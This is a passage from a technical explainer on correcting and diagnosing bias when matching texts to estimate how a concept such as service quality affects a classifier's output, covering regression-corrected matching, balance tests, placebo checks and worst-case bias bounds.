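The third condition is also of little help in choosing a regression, because it limits how fast the number of polynomial terms may grow as the sample size goes to infinity. With four covariates, the power is 1/38, which taken literally allows fewer than 1.5 terms for a million texts. A linear regression on four covariates already has five. For actual data, Abadie and Imbens use ordinary linear regression, which the theorem doesn't cover unless the true relationship is linear. Support for the practical version therefore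 comes mainly from tests.

### Regression plus weighted residuals

The correction has another form, which makes clear when a wrong regression does no harm. Lin, Ding and Han (2021), in *Estimation based on nearest neighbor matching*, rewrite the corrected estimate of the effect on all texts as

regression estimate + (1/N) × [sum of w × residual over texts with the concept − sum of w × residual over texts without it]

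The two regressions predict each text's output with and without the concept, and the regression estimate is the average difference between these predictions. A residual is a text's actual output minus its predicted output. The weight w equals 1 + T/K, where K is the number of matches per text and T is the number of times the text is used as a match for other texts.

The weights approximate inverse probabilities. Suppose three quarters of the reviews with certain covariates report good service. There are then three good-service reviews to match for every bad-service one, so each bad-service review serves as a match about 3K times and has a weight of about 4. This is 1 divided by its probability of reporting bad service, which is 0.25. Weighting this way makes the bad-service reviews resemble the whole collection. If the regression predicts too low an output for some kind of review, the weighted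 residuals measure the average error and cancel it.

This makes the estimate doubly robust, meaning that it approaches the true effect if either the regression or the weights are right. Lin and colleagues show that matching supplies suitable weights if the number of matches per text grows with the sample, but more slowly than N/log N, and the covariate distributions meet certain conditions. With a single match per text, the weights do not converge as the sample grows. For example, a bad-service review that should serve as a match three times may serve seven times or not at all.

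A corrected estimate with one match can approach the true effect even if the regression is wrong, because the matching error and the predicted gap both shrink to zero as the matches get closer. But with many covariates, finding matches that close takes very large samples.

The regression must be close to right and the distributions smooth for the estimate to also reach the lowest possible variance. The proof uses a version of the method with cross-fitting, in which the analyst fits the regression on one part of the texts, corrects the pairs in the other part, and then swaps the parts. This keeps the regression from fitting quirks of the outputs it is meant to correct.

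Double robustness protects against a wrong formula, such as a straight line where the true relationship curves, but not against a missing covariate. If nobody labelled food, neither the regression nor the weights account for it, and both are wrong in the same way.

### The job-training test

To test the correction, Abadie and Imbens used data from a job-training program that assigned places at random. Comparing the two randomized groups gives a trustworthy estimate that training raised yearly earnings by $1,800, with a 95% confidence interval from $490 to $3,100. They then replaced the randomized comparison group with 2,490 people from a general household survey and tried to recover the effect by matching. This was difficult because the survey group was much better off. After the program, the trainees earned on average $15,200 less than the survey group.

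With one match per trainee, the estimate was 2.09 without the correction and 2.45 with it. Both lie well inside the experimental interval, but the correction moved the estimate slightly further from 1.80. There was little left to correct because the pairs were already close, and the two people in every pair had the same ethnicity, marital status and employment history.

The correction helped when the matches were worse. With 16 matches per trainee, the corrected estimate was still 2.48, but the uncorrected estimate fell to 0.47, just below the interval, and stayed outside it with more matches. When every trainee was matched to all 2,490 people, the uncorrected estimate was the raw difference of −15.20, while the corrected estimate was 0.84, still inside the interval.

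That last figure involves no real matching. If every candidate is matched to every trainee, the procedure is just fitting a regression to the comparison group and using it to predict what the trainees would have earned without the training. A correction of $16,000 then depends entirely on extending a straight line far beyond most of the data.

An estimate from one dataset can be accurate by luck, so Abadie and Imbens also simulated 10,000 similar datasets with the true effect set to 2.0. Coverage is the share of nominal 95% confidence intervals that contained the true effect.

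| Matches | Bias, uncorrected | Bias, corrected | Typical error, uncorrected | Typical error, corrected | Coverage, uncorrected | Coverage, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.49 | 0.04 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 93% | 96% |
| 4 | −0.85 | 0.05 | 1.03 | 0.60 | 72% | 94% |
| 16 | −1.80 | 0.17 | 1.89 | 0.62 | 7% | 90% |
| 64 | −3.27 | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.65 | 0% | 87% |
| 2,490 (all) | −19.06 | −2.04 | 19.07 | 2.28 | 0% | 9% |

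The typical error is the root mean square error, which includes both bias and chance variation. The correction reduced it at every number of matches, and it was lowest with four matches and the correction. Four matches gave less chance variation than one, and the regression removed most of the bias that the extra matches added.

The linear regression in these simulations was misspecified, because Abadie and Imbens had generated earnings from a nonlinear model in which some people earned nothing and the effects of the covariates depended on one another. Without matching, linear regression had a bias of −2.04, and a more flexible quadratic regression had a bias of +2.70. With close matches, only small differences remained, and the same linear regression was accurate enough to correct for them.

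### Poor overlap and wrong regressions

Some later simulation results are less favourable. In *New Evidence on the Finite Sample Properties of Propensity Score Reweighting*, Busso, DiNardo and McCrary (2013) drew samples of 780 people modelled on the same job-training data. Most trainees had a probability of treatment above 0.8, but the comparison group in the sample they plotted had only five people in that range. The true effect was $2,334.

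With four matches per trainee, the correction reduced the bias from 169 to 20 dollars but raised the variance by 57%, increasing the standard deviation from about 1,790 to 2,250 dollars. In a sample of this size, the added noise was larger than the reduction in bias. When Busso and colleagues made the two groups more alike, the correction reduced the bias from 34 to 13 dollars and left the variance almost unchanged, as the theorem predicts.

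They also compared matching with reweighting, which keeps all comparison units and weights them by their estimated odds of treatment. Reweighting did better when overlap was good, with a variance about 12% lower than that of the leading matching methods. When overlap was poor, they consider corrected matching one of the most effective methods. This favours matching for texts, where overlap is often poor because rich covariates predict the target concept very well.

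Another of their experiments used deliberately wrong regressions. Each sample had 400 units with four covariates, every unit had four matches, and the true effect was 1. The outcome depended on the covariates themselves, on products of two covariates, or on both. The table gives the absolute bias.

| Outcome depends on | Uncorrected | Right regression | Wrong regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single covariates | 0.208 | 0.000 | 0.205 (products only) |
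| Products | 0.114 | 0.001 | 0.115 (single covariates only) |
| Both | 0.028 | 0.000 | 0.029 (single covariates only), 0.057 (products only) |
| Products, while treatment depends on single covariates | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.014 (single covariates only) |

Correcting with a wrong regression can increase the bias. Busso and colleagues conclude that it doesn't, and their first two rows support this, but the last two contain exceptions. A regression on only the products doubled the bias from 0.028 to 0.057, and in the last row a wrong regression created a bias where there had been almost none. This probably happened for the same reason as in the restaurant example, where errors from food and length partly cancelled and removing only one of them made the estimate worse. The correction is still a useful precaution in these simulations.

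More recent work also indicates that close matches are the best protection. Hui and Chan analysed the job-training data with a comparison group that seems to have been much more like the trainees. When they used every member of that group as a match, the uncorrected estimate was −3.65 instead of −15.20, and the corrected one was 1.83, very close to their experimental figure of 1.79. With one match, the uncorrected estimate was 1.14 and the corrected one was 1.82. The regression had a much smaller difference to correct than in the original test.

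The corrected one-match estimate was 1.82 with a standard error of 1.26, so it is not clearly different from zero. Hui and Chan's method, which also uses the leftover candidates, gave 2.02 with a standard error of 1.22. In their simulations with a wrong regression, this method was less biased than ordinary corrected matching. They advise against Lin and colleagues' approach of letting the number of matches grow with the sample, because nobody knows in practice whether the regression is right.

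Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Matching-Based Nonparametric Estimation of Group Average Treatment Effects*, use corrected matches to estimate how an effect changes with one chosen covariate, such as how the effect of a psoriasis treatment changes with age. They compute a corrected difference for every patient and average these differences among patients of similar age. They prove that the resulting estimator is doubly robust, and they recommend it when some patients have a treatment probability close to 0 or 1, because these probabilities make inverse-probability weights unstable. One drawback they list is that the correction depends on extrapolation, which plain matching does not.

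An auditor could use this method to test whether service affects a classifier's predictions more in short reviews than in long ones. The same averages would show whether an overall effect is near zero because positive effects in some texts cancel out negative effects in others.

### The standard error after matching

A matched estimate needs its own formula for the standard error because some texts serve as matches many times. For the effect on the N₁ texts with the concept, the variance due to wording is

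(1/N₁²) × [sum of σ² over texts with the concept + sum of (T/K)² × σ² over texts without it]

where σ² is the variance of the classifier's output among texts with the same concept value and the same covariates. T and K are again the number of times a text serves as a match and the number of matches per text.

Suppose that 100 good-service reviews have one match each and that σ is 0.10 everywhere. If the 100 matches are all different, the standard error is 0.014. If 20 bad-service reviews each serve as a match five times, the standard error is 0.024, because a peculiar phrase in one of them affects five differences.

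To estimate σ², Abadie and Imbens match each text a second time, to its nearest neighbour with the same concept value, and take half the squared difference between the two outputs. For two similar bad-service reviews with outputs of 0.34 and 0.44, this gives 0.005. An estimate from one pair is very unreliable, but the errors average out over many texts, and the resulting standard error is correct in large samples.

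In CEBaB, the nearest neighbour of an edited review is often another edit of the same original, and the two share most of their words. The model's outputs for them will be unusually close, so the standard error will be too small. An analyst should look for the neighbour among texts from other originals.

The formula gives the uncertainty about the average effect in the texts at hand. An auditor who has all of a company's applications from one year may want that. Someone who wants to generalize to future applications must add the variation of the effect from text to text, which widens the interval.

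The formula also ignores uncertainty in the regression, so its standard error becomes less reliable as the estimate depends more on the regression. In the job-training simulations, this made little difference with four matches, where the average standard error was 0.59 and the corrected estimates actually varied by 0.60. With 64 matches, the figures were 0.52 and 0.63. With all 2,490, they were 0.37 and 1.00, which helps explain why only 9% of the intervals contained the true effect.

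Predicted covariates are another source of uncertainty. In *Matching on the Estimated Propensity Score*, Abadie and Imbens prove that estimating the probability of treatment before matching on it changes the variance of the matching estimate, and derive an adjustment specific to propensity scores. Food labels from a trained predictor raise a similar problem, which the formula above ignores because it treats the labels as known.

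### Correcting a classifier's outputs

No published study appears to have used the Abadie–Imbens correction to estimate the effect of a concept on a classifier. The matching methods compared on CEBaB and LIBERTy all subtract the raw outputs. Anyone with the CEBaB data could test how well the correction works for classifiers by checking whether the corrected estimates are closer to the effects measured from human edits.

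Outcomes are much easier to obtain from a classifier than from a job-training program, so the analyst can fit the outcome regression to every available bad-service review, including those too different to serve as matches. With 100,000 reviews instead of a few hundred, the regression can include nonlinear terms and interactions between covariates, and its slopes will be precise.

Fitting the regression only to the matched reviews can be better than using every review. In the job-training study, Abadie and Imbens fitted it only to the comparison units that had served as matches. If the analyst fits a straight line to all restaurant reviews, 600-word complaints that resemble none of the good-service reviews may distort it. A line fitted to the matches describes the region where the analyst needs predictions. A flexible regression could use all the reviews and still fit that region well, and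 there are enough reviews for cross-fitting.

Correcting for differences in length is straightforward, but correcting for differences in concepts is harder. If the analyst matches on predicted labels and requires them to agree, both texts in each pair have the same predicted food label. The regression then can't correct for food, even if wrong labels have led to matches that describe worse food than the original texts.

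Using the predictor's probabilities instead of its labels in the regression may recover part of this difference, but not the part the predictor can't detect.

The correction also works for texts that a language model has rewritten. If the model makes reviews 15 words longer whenever it changes what they say about the service, the analyst can estimate the effect of the extra words and subtract it in the same way.

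### When the covariates contain the target concept

Embeddings record much more about a text than a handful of labels do, so they may supply covariates that the labels miss. But they also record the target concept, so correcting for them can subtract the effect that the analyst wants to measure.

Suppose one coordinate of the embedding measures how warmly a review describes the service. It averages +1 in good-service reviews and −1 in their matches, and the classifier's output rises by 0.10 per unit, so the effect of good service is 0.20. Bad-service reviews also vary in warmth, from about −1.5 for furious ones to −0.5 for mild ones, so a regression fitted to them has the same slope of 0.10. It predicts an average gap of 2 × 0.10 = 0.20 between good-service reviews and their matches. The correction subtracts this gap, which reduces the estimated effect to zero.

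The regression is already perfectly accurate in this example. The error comes from using it to predict the score of a bad-service review that describes the service as warmly as a good-service review does, because no such review exists. A regression that recovered only half the slope would remove half the effect. A small estimate after correcting on embeddings could therefore mean either that the classifier hardly responds to service or that the correction removed much of the effect.

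Lin Gui and Victor Veitch addressed a closely related problem in a 2023 paper on apparent overlap violations in text. They ask, for example, how an email's politeness affects the time until a reply. The full text always shows whether the email is polite, so there is no overlap if the analyst adjusts for all of it. But there may still be overlap if the analyst adjusts only for the parts that confound the comparison, such as the topic, because these can occur in both polite and rude emails.

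Their method trains a language model to predict the outcome from the text, with separate predictions for polite and rude emails. The two predicted outcomes then replace the full text as covariates. This removes information that identifies politeness but does not otherwise help predict the reply time, and keeps information about a confounding topic, which does help predict it. The method then estimates the probability of politeness from the two predicted outcomes and combines it with them in a doubly robust estimate.

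This would solve only part of the problem in the restaurant example. Words that merely reveal whether the service was good or bad would drop out, but the degree of warmth would remain because it still affects the classifier's output among reviews that all report bad service. The analyst first has to decide whether "good service" means any favourable report or a particular degree of praise.

A simpler precaution is to use different covariates for matching and regression. The analyst can match on an embedding, which brings the texts closer in many respects, and fit the regression only to named covariates such as food, ambiance and length. The correction then can't remove differences in tone or vocabulary, but it is much less likely to remove the effect of service. It can still remove some of that effect if service influences one of the covariates, such as length if angry diners write more.

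### Rewriting twice

An analyst can also cancel unwanted differences without regression by arranging for both texts in a comparison to have them. In 2024, David Reber and colleagues proposed such a method, RATE, for reward models, which score a language model's responses, usually as a stand-in for human preferences.

RATE uses a language model to rewrite a response so that it has the other value of the target concept. The language model also makes unrequested changes. It may correct spelling, remove odd formatting or make the prose smoother, and the reward model may respond to these changes too. RATE therefore rewrites the response a second time, back to the original concept value, and compares the two rewrites instead of comparing the first rewrite with the original.

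In the restaurant example, the classifier gives a good-service review a score of 0.79 and would give its true counterfactual text 0.59. Suppose that the rewriting model's polishing adds 0.05 to any score.

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| Original, good service | 0.79 |
| First rewrite, bad service | 0.64 |
| Second rewrite, good service again | 0.84 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives 0.15, which is too low. Comparing the two rewrites gives the true effect of 0.20, because both scores include the 0.05 and it cancels out. The analyst doesn't need to know or measure what the rewriting model changed, which is the main advantage over a regression correction.

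The errors cancel only if the unwanted changes in both rewrites have the same average effect on the score. If the second rewrite polishes the text further and adds another 0.02, the estimate is 0.22. Changes that depend on the direction of the rewrite don't cancel either. For example, a model may add a complaint about the price when it makes the service bad and remove it when it makes the service good. The complaint then appears in only one of the two texts, so its effect becomes part of the estimate.

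Matching twice would not have the same benefit as rewriting twice in RATE. An analyst could match a good-service review to a bad-service one, match that bad-service review to another good-service one, and compare the two matches. But the second match comes from a group in which good food is more common, so its food will tend to be better than the first match's. The two rewrites in RATE share their unwanted changes because the same model produced both, whereas two real reviews come from different diners at different meals.

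## Detecting the differences that remain

After a regression correction or a second rewrite, the compared texts may still differ in ways that bias the estimate. An analyst can check for these differences by comparing labelled properties, one at a time or many at once, by asking people to read the pairs, or by looking for an estimated effect where the true effect is zero.

### Standardized differences

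It is hard to say whether a gap of 40 words is larger than a gap of 20 percentage points in good food. The standardized difference puts both on one scale by dividing each gap by the typical spread of the property:

d = (mean₁ − mean₀) / √[(s₁² + s₀²) / 2]

Here mean₁ and s₁ are the mean and standard deviation among the texts with the target concept, and mean₀ and s₀ are those among their matches. For a yes-or-no property, the mean is the share p of texts that have it, and the variance is p(1 − p).

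In the worked example, 70% of the good-service texts and 50% of their matches describe good food, so d = 0.20 / √[(0.21 + 0.25) / 2] = 0.42. If length has a standard deviation of 42 words in both groups, the 40-word gap gives d = −0.95.

Both values are far above the usual threshold of 0.1. *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups* (Austin, 2009) attributes that threshold to "some researchers" and notes that there is no clear consensus on it. *Assessing Balance*, a guide to MatchIt, a matching program for the statistical language R, recommends 0.1 in general and 0.05 for covariates that may strongly affect the outcome. It accepts higher values if the analyst also adjusts for the covariates after matching.

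In small samples, standardized differences often exceed these thresholds by chance. When Austin randomly swapped values within 100 matched pairs of patients, 95% of the standardized differences for one blood measurement fell between −0.23 and 0.23. With 200 pairs, the range was −0.17 to 0.17. A difference of 0.15 in a small sample therefore doesn't prove that the matching method is faulty. But it still distorts the estimate from that sample, because the classifier responds to the food in those texts whether or not the imbalance arose by chance.

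Matched groups can also have equal averages but differ in how properties combine. Suppose that half of the texts in each group describe good food and half describe good ambiance. In the good-service group, the same texts describe both, while among the matches the two properties are independent. Both standardized differences are zero, but 50% of the good-service texts and only 25% of the matches describe both good food and good ambiance. If the classifier adds 0.10 for that combination, the bias is 0.025.

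Matched groups can be balanced on each covariate and still differ in the product of two covariates. Austin simulated this with a treatment that had no effect. Matching that ignored the product left standardized differences of at most 0.04 in the individual covariates but 0.45 in the product. The estimated effect was 0.35, compared with 0.02 when matching included the product. Analysts should therefore also compute standardized differences for products and squares of the covariates, and compare the covariates' variances between the matched groups.

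Length needs its own check because many matching methods ignore it. Roberts, Stewart and Nielsen, in *Adjusting for Confounding with Text Matching*, match documents on topic proportions, so a short text can match a long one with the same mix of topics. Cosine similarity between word counts also ignores length because duplicating a review's text doubles every count but doesn't change its similarity to other texts. A readability score based on word and sentence length is another simple check, and it picks up some differences in style that concept labels miss.

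A useful check is to compare the matched texts on properties that were not used directly in the matching. Mozer and colleagues studied 2,401 intensive-care patients with sepsis, about half of whom had a heart ultrasound. The nurses' notes mentioned Lasix, a drug for heart failure, for 10% of the patients with an ultrasound and 28% of the others, a standardized difference of about 0.47. Matching on numerical data such as laboratory results barely reduced this gap, but matching on the notes as well reduced it considerably. The estimated effect on survival rose only from 4.8 to 5.0 percentage points. Evidently, a large imbalance can have little influence on an estimate, or another imbalance can happen to offset it.

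### Testing many properties at once

Nobody can inspect every combination of covariates by hand. Gagnon-Bartsch and Shem-Tov (2016), in *The Classification Permutation Test*, use prediction instead: if the groups are alike, nothing in the covariates should reveal which group a text belongs to. To apply their test to matched reviews, the analyst trains a second model, here called the group predictor:

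1. Train the group predictor to tell the good-service texts from their matches, using the covariates, and record its accuracy.
2. Shuffle the group labels at random, retrain the predictor and record the accuracy again. For matched pairs, swap the labels only within pairs.
3. Repeat the shuffling several hundred times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the accuracy was at least as high as with the real labels.

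The retraining matters because a flexible model can find patterns in noise. In data on 1,003 criminal defendants, Gagnon-Bartsch and Shem-Tov tried a standard likelihood ratio test with 206 coefficients. It wrongly detected an imbalance in 34% to 37% of random assignments, although its nominal error rate was 5%. Their test avoids this because the predictor overfits the shuffled labels as much as the real ones.

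In simulations, each of three covariates had the same distribution in both groups of 100 units, and only the correlations between the covariates differed, which a table of averages can't reveal. The permutation test detected this difference more often than two older tests, as long as the model predicting group membership allowed for interactions between covariates. It also found a clear imbalance in a published study of bombed and unbombed villages in Chechnya, even though matching had balanced nearly every covariate individually.

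A kernel two-sample test needs no group predictor. It uses a similarity score between texts and computes

average similarity within group 1 + average similarity within group 0 − 2 × average similarity between the groups

If the averages within the groups are 0.62 and 0.60 and the average between them is 0.58, the result is 0.06. Again, shuffling the labels shows how large a value could arise by chance. *New multivariate tests for assessing covariate balance in matched observational studies* (2016) uses the same benchmark for two tests based on which units are close neighbours. A good result means the balance is comparable to that of a randomized experiment.

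With 300 pairs and 768-coordinate embeddings, a linear predictor can almost always separate the groups perfectly, whatever their labels. Its accuracy is then 100% for the real labels and for every shuffle, so the test can't detect an imbalance. Gagnon-Bartsch and Shem-Tov describe a variant that avoids this problem by measuring accuracy on units left out of training. Reused matches can make the test find an imbalance that doesn't exist. If one bad-service review serves as a match five times, the predictor can memorize it, and the real labels look more predictable than shuffled ones. The simplest remedy is to run the test on pairs that don't share a match.

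### Why a test on full texts fails

In medical studies, the treatment is not one of the covariates, but the full text of a review contains the target concept. A classifier that predicts a review's group from its full text can therefore use phrases like "friendly waiter" and "rude waiter" to reach nearly 100% accuracy, even if every match is the true counterfactual text and there is no matching bias. This accuracy can't be used to check balance because it is near 100% for both good and terrible matches.

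Roberts and colleagues recommend checking whether the words that best predict treatment before matching are balanced afterwards, but this check has the same problem. In their studies the treatment was censorship of a social media post or the gender of an article's author, so an imbalance in any word could indicate confounding. When the treatment is good service, the most predictive words would include "attentive" and "rude", which have to differ between the groups.

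One solution is to run the test only on named covariates such as food, ambiance, noise and length. The test can then detect differences in how these covariates combine, but not differences that nobody has labelled.

Another option is to delete every sentence about the service and run the test on the remaining text. This leaves indirect traces of the service, such as "we won't be back", and loses whatever else the deleted sentences said. Removing particular kinds of words has similar problems. When Mozer and colleagues matched news articles to compare their political slant, they kept only nouns and verbs to avoid matching on language closely tied to the slant. In restaurant reviews, that rule would remove "friendly" and "rude", but also "delicious" and "bland".

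A third solution is to remove the concept from the embedding by finding the direction that separates good from bad service and subtracting each text's component along it. The result depends on how the analyst chooses that direction. Suppose an embedding has one coordinate for service and one for food. The good-service texts average 1 and 0.7 on these, and their matches average −1 and 0.5. If the analyst uses the line between these two averages as the service direction, removing it removes the difference in food as well as the difference in service. The averages will then always be equal, however bad the matches are, so comparing them can't reveal the differences that remain.

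It is safer to learn the direction from other texts that differ only in service, such as the human edits in CEBaB. In this example, that direction would be the service coordinate alone, and the food averages of 0.7 and 0.5 would remain visible.

Even then, removal can leave too much or too little information. A flexible group predictor may still detect the service from combinations of coordinates, which makes good matches look unbalanced. Or the embedding may represent praise for food and praise for service largely along one direction, so that removing the service also hides a difference in food. Two trial runs can reveal these problems. After removal, the predictor's accuracy should be close to 50% on pairs of texts edited only in their service, and clearly above 50% on two sets of reviews chosen to have the same service but different food.

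### What a p-value cannot show

A non-significant result doesn't show that the groups are balanced. In the worked example, the groups differ by 20 points in good food. If food varies independently within each pair, the p-value for this difference is 0.003 with 100 pairs. If the analyst discards 80 pairs at random, it rises to about 0.19, which most analysts would call non-significant. The remaining pairs are no better matched on average, and food still adds 0.05 to the expected estimate.

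In large samples, by contrast, a significance test can detect differences that barely affect the estimate. With 10,000 pairs, a difference of two percentage points (70% against 68%) gives a p-value of about 0.002 but would change the estimate by only 0.005.

MatchIt reports no hypothesis tests of balance for these reasons, and because balance is a property of the sample rather than of the population it came from. But *A review of the use of propensity score diagnostics* examined 894 articles in leading medical journals and found that hypothesis tests were the most common balance check among those that reported one. About a fifth of the articles reported no check.

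A permutation test's p-value has the same limits, so the analyst should also report how well the group predictor separates the groups. A common measure is the C-statistic, the chance that the predictor assigns a random treated unit a higher probability of treatment than a random untreated one. It is 0.5 if the predictor does no better than chance. *Machine learning for improving high‐dimensional proxy confounder adjustment in healthcare database studies* describes a simulation study in which the C-statistic of a predictor retrained on the matched sample was consistently associated with the bias in the estimate. That study concerned medical treatments, and its result could carry over to texts only if the covariates exclude the target concept.

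### Reading the pairs

People can notice differences that nobody thought to label. Mozer and colleagues used human ratings to compare 130 ways of matching 1,796 Fox News articles with 1,565 CNN articles. Together, the methods produced 30,647 different pairs. The researchers recruited 505 people online to rate 505 pairs, including 50 that no method had matched. Each pair received about nine ratings, from 0 for unrelated articles to 10 for articles about the same event.

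The ratings differed widely between methods. One method based on ten topics found 1,605 pairs with an average quality of only 1.41. Cosine similarity between weighted word counts found 582 pairs with an average quality of 7.06. Mozer and colleagues then trained a model to predict the ratings from 104 automatic distance measures. On a separate set of 472 pairs, its predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.94. An analyst with similar documents could therefore rate a few hundred pairs and use a model to estimate the rest.

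Ratings are useful only if the raters focus on the right differences. The news raters judged whether two articles covered the same event, which is easy for untrained readers. Mozer and colleagues considered untrained raters unsuitable for the intensive-care notes, so they measured how many medically meaningful concepts two notes shared, using a list drawn up with doctors. Raters of restaurant reviews would need instructions to ignore the service and compare everything else.

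Roberts and colleagues also recommend reading matched documents to check whether the matching was too loose or the summary of the text lost an important distinction, such as the one between a protest and a parade. In one of their own pairs, both posts concern protests in the Chinese city of Shifang. The censored post is an angry account of shopkeepers refusing to serve the police, and the uncensored one announces that the government has cancelled the industrial project behind the protests. The posts differ in tone, so a sentiment classifier would probably score them very differently.

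Human judges may prefer one matching method over others even if none finds good matches. In *Causal Matching with Text Embeddings*, Zhang, Kennard and colleagues (2023) studied a machine-learning conference that began hiding authors' names from reviewers in 2018. They used embeddings to match manuscripts from 2017 to ones from 2018. Three of the researchers then compared three matches for each of 100 titles from 2017, without knowing how each match was chosen: one from the embedding, one from propensity scores and one picked at random. They preferred the embedding's match in 70% of their judgements, with moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

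Matching on embeddings changed the estimated effect of hiding names from −0.25 to −0.17 points on a ten-point scale. The judges' preference suggests that these matches were closer in subject, but it provides little evidence about whether they were closer in research quality, which surely affects review scores and which nobody can judge from a title. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the embeddings may not measure quality either.

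As a check for matching bias, similarity ratings are also limited because they don't record the direction of a difference. If many pairs differ strongly in food, but the match describes better food as often as worse, the ratings will be low even though the errors cancel in the average effect. If every match describes slightly worse food, the ratings will be high but the estimate will be biased. Asking raters which review is more positive about the food is more informative. In the worked example, they would choose the good-service text in 35% of pairs and its match in 15%, and call the rest equal, which recovers the 20-point difference.

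### Placebo comparisons

A placebo comparison applies the matching method to cases where the true effect is zero, so any effect it finds must be error. For example, an analyst could match bad-service reviews to other bad-service reviews and compare the classifier's outputs.

A placebo comparison can reveal the bias only if its pairs have the same imbalance as the real pairs. Suppose the analyst splits the bad-service reviews at random and matches one half to the other. On average, the two halves describe equally good food and have equally long reviews, so the expected difference in output is zero even if the real pairs have a large bias.

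The analyst can estimate the bias by deliberately recreating the imbalance. For each good-service text, they find a substitute, which is a bad-service review with the same food label and about the same length, and compare the classifier's output on it with the output on the original text's match. On average, the substitutes are 40 words shorter than the matches and their rate of good food is 20 percentage points higher. The invented classifier gives a difference of 0.03, which equals the matching bias. With a real classifier, the comparison would also include effects that a linear regression misses. But it reproduces only the measured differences, so if good-service reviews are also less sarcastic, the substitutes may not be.

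A natural contrast can reproduce some unmeasured differences too. Management is the confounder behind service and food, so the analyst could compare bad-service reviews of restaurants whose service is usually good with those of restaurants whose service is usually bad. If the outputs for the two groups differ after matching, something associated with management is still unbalanced. But "bad service" may mean a slow evening at the first kind of restaurant and an insult at the second, in which case the true effect isn't quite zero.

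Researchers who study people can use an earlier period as a placebo test. Roberts and colleagues checked whether users whose posts were censored had already differed from their matches before the censorship under study could have affected them. On one measure of censorship, the groups were the same before and differed afterwards, at 0.25 and 0.20. Medical researchers also use outcomes that the treatment can't affect. *Risk of aortic aneurysm or dissection following use of fluoroquinolones*, a study of antibiotics, estimated its systematic error from a set of such outcomes and also required standardized differences below 0.1.

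A review has no earlier period, but the analyst can delete the sentences about service from both texts in every real pair and run the classifier again. Service can then no longer contribute directly to the difference. What remains comes from the food, the length, the sarcasm and everything else in the actual pairs, labelled or not. In the worked example, the difference would be 0.03 if the deleted passages were equally long. This is a stronger check than comparing substitutes, but the shortened reviews may read oddly, and a real classifier may respond to that. The classifier may also give food a different weight when a review doesn't mention service. The analyst could use the human edits in CEBaB to test this method too.

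### Weighting each difference by its influence

Length has a standardized difference of −0.95 in the worked example, more than twice the size of the 0.42 for food. An analyst who fixed the largest imbalance first would start with length. But food causes the larger error:

| Property | Standardized difference | Contribution to the bias | Bias if the standardized difference were 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
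| Good food | 0.42 | +0.05 | 0.012 |
| Length | −0.95 | −0.02 | 0.002 |

A single threshold for all covariates makes little sense. As the last column shows, a standardized difference of 0.1 in food causes nearly six times as much bias as the same difference in length.

A better measure weights each difference by how strongly the classifier responds to it. *The prognostic analogue of the propensity score* (Hansen, 2008) defines a prognostic score, which summarizes how the covariates relate to the outcome rather than to the treatment. For a good-service review, the prognostic score is the output that the outcome regression predicts for a bad-service review with the same covariates. In the worked example, the average score is 0.515 for the good-service texts and 0.485 for their matches. The gap of 0.03 is the bias, in the units of the classifier's output.

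MatchIt reports that balance on the prognostic score is highly correlated with bias in the estimated effect. The usual objection is that the score requires outcomes, which analysts shouldn't use while choosing matches. According to MatchIt, this is less serious because the score uses only outcomes from the untreated group. For a classifier, the analyst can reduce the problem further by fitting the score to bad-service reviews that are not in any pair. Matching on label-tuned embeddings uses a similar idea, but those embeddings also reflect the service, which a prognostic score should leave out.

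The weights also show which differences the analyst can ignore, such as how often reviews mention waiters' names if the classifier doesn't respond to names. Requiring matched reviews to mention names equally often could make them less similar in what they say about food. *Machine learning for improving high‐dimensional proxy confounder adjustment in healthcare database studies* describes a related problem in medicine, where balancing variables that affect the outcome only through the treatment makes estimates worse. These variables are often hard to identify among thousands of covariates.

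Roberts and colleagues accepted a similar tradeoff when they matched articles on international relations by women to articles by other authors. Their method balanced many of the words most associated with author gender but made the imbalance in weakly associated words substantially worse. They expected this to cause little bias because those words had been nearly balanced before matching. With a classifier, the analyst can check this kind of assumption by measuring how the output responds to those words.

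The analyst should report each contribution separately as well as the total gap in prognostic scores, because the errors from food and length partly cancel in the total, and the estimate of how much they cancel depends on both weights being right. If the true weight of food were 0.30 instead of 0.25, the gap would be 0.04 instead of 0.03.

If the analyst has already corrected the estimate with the regression that produces the prognostic scores, the gap in those scores is the amount they subtracted, so it provides no new evidence. A score from a more flexible regression, or from one that includes covariates the correction left out, can still reveal an error. No such score can detect differences that none of the covariates reflect, and estimating how much those could matter requires a sensitivity analysis.

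## Bounding the bias that cannot be removed

A matched estimate can still be biased because the matched texts differ in measured covariates, such as length, or in unmeasured properties, such as sarcasm. Analysts can't calculate either bias exactly, but they can bound its size under a stated assumption. For measured covariates, they assume a limit on how quickly the classifier's average output changes with them. For unmeasured properties, they assume limits on how strongly the properties affect the output and how much more common they are in one group of texts than in the other.

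### The worst case for measured differences

Let μ₀ again be the outcome regression for bad-service texts. When a good-service review x has the match m, the measured covariates add μ₀(x) − μ₀(m) to the error. Suppose that μ₀ changes by at most L for each unit of covariate distance d. Then

|μ₀(x) − μ₀(m)| ≤ L × d(x, m)

and the average error over all pairs is at most L times the mean distance between matched texts. If L is 0.5 and the mean distance is 0.3, the bias is at most 0.15. A matched estimate of 0.20 is then compatible with any effect from 0.05 to 0.35, before allowing for chance or unmeasured properties.

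This limit holds for any way of matching, but nearest-neighbour matching can minimize the worst-case error. Kallus (2016), in *Generalized Optimal Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, considered every way of weighting the candidates with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Among these, giving each text its nearest candidate leads to the smallest worst-case error if the covariates fully determine the outcome. It also minimizes the Wasserstein or "earth mover's" distance between the two groups, which is the least average distance that one group's texts must be moved to turn it into the other. If the outcome also varies for other reasons, as a classifier's output does among texts with the same labels, averaging over more candidates can reduce the total error.

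With nearest matches, the bias reaches its worst case of 0.15 if the average output on bad-service texts rises by 0.5 for each unit of distance from the nearest candidate. This would be a strange pattern, because the output would rise only in the gaps between candidates, where the good-service reviews are, and the candidates' own outputs would not show it.

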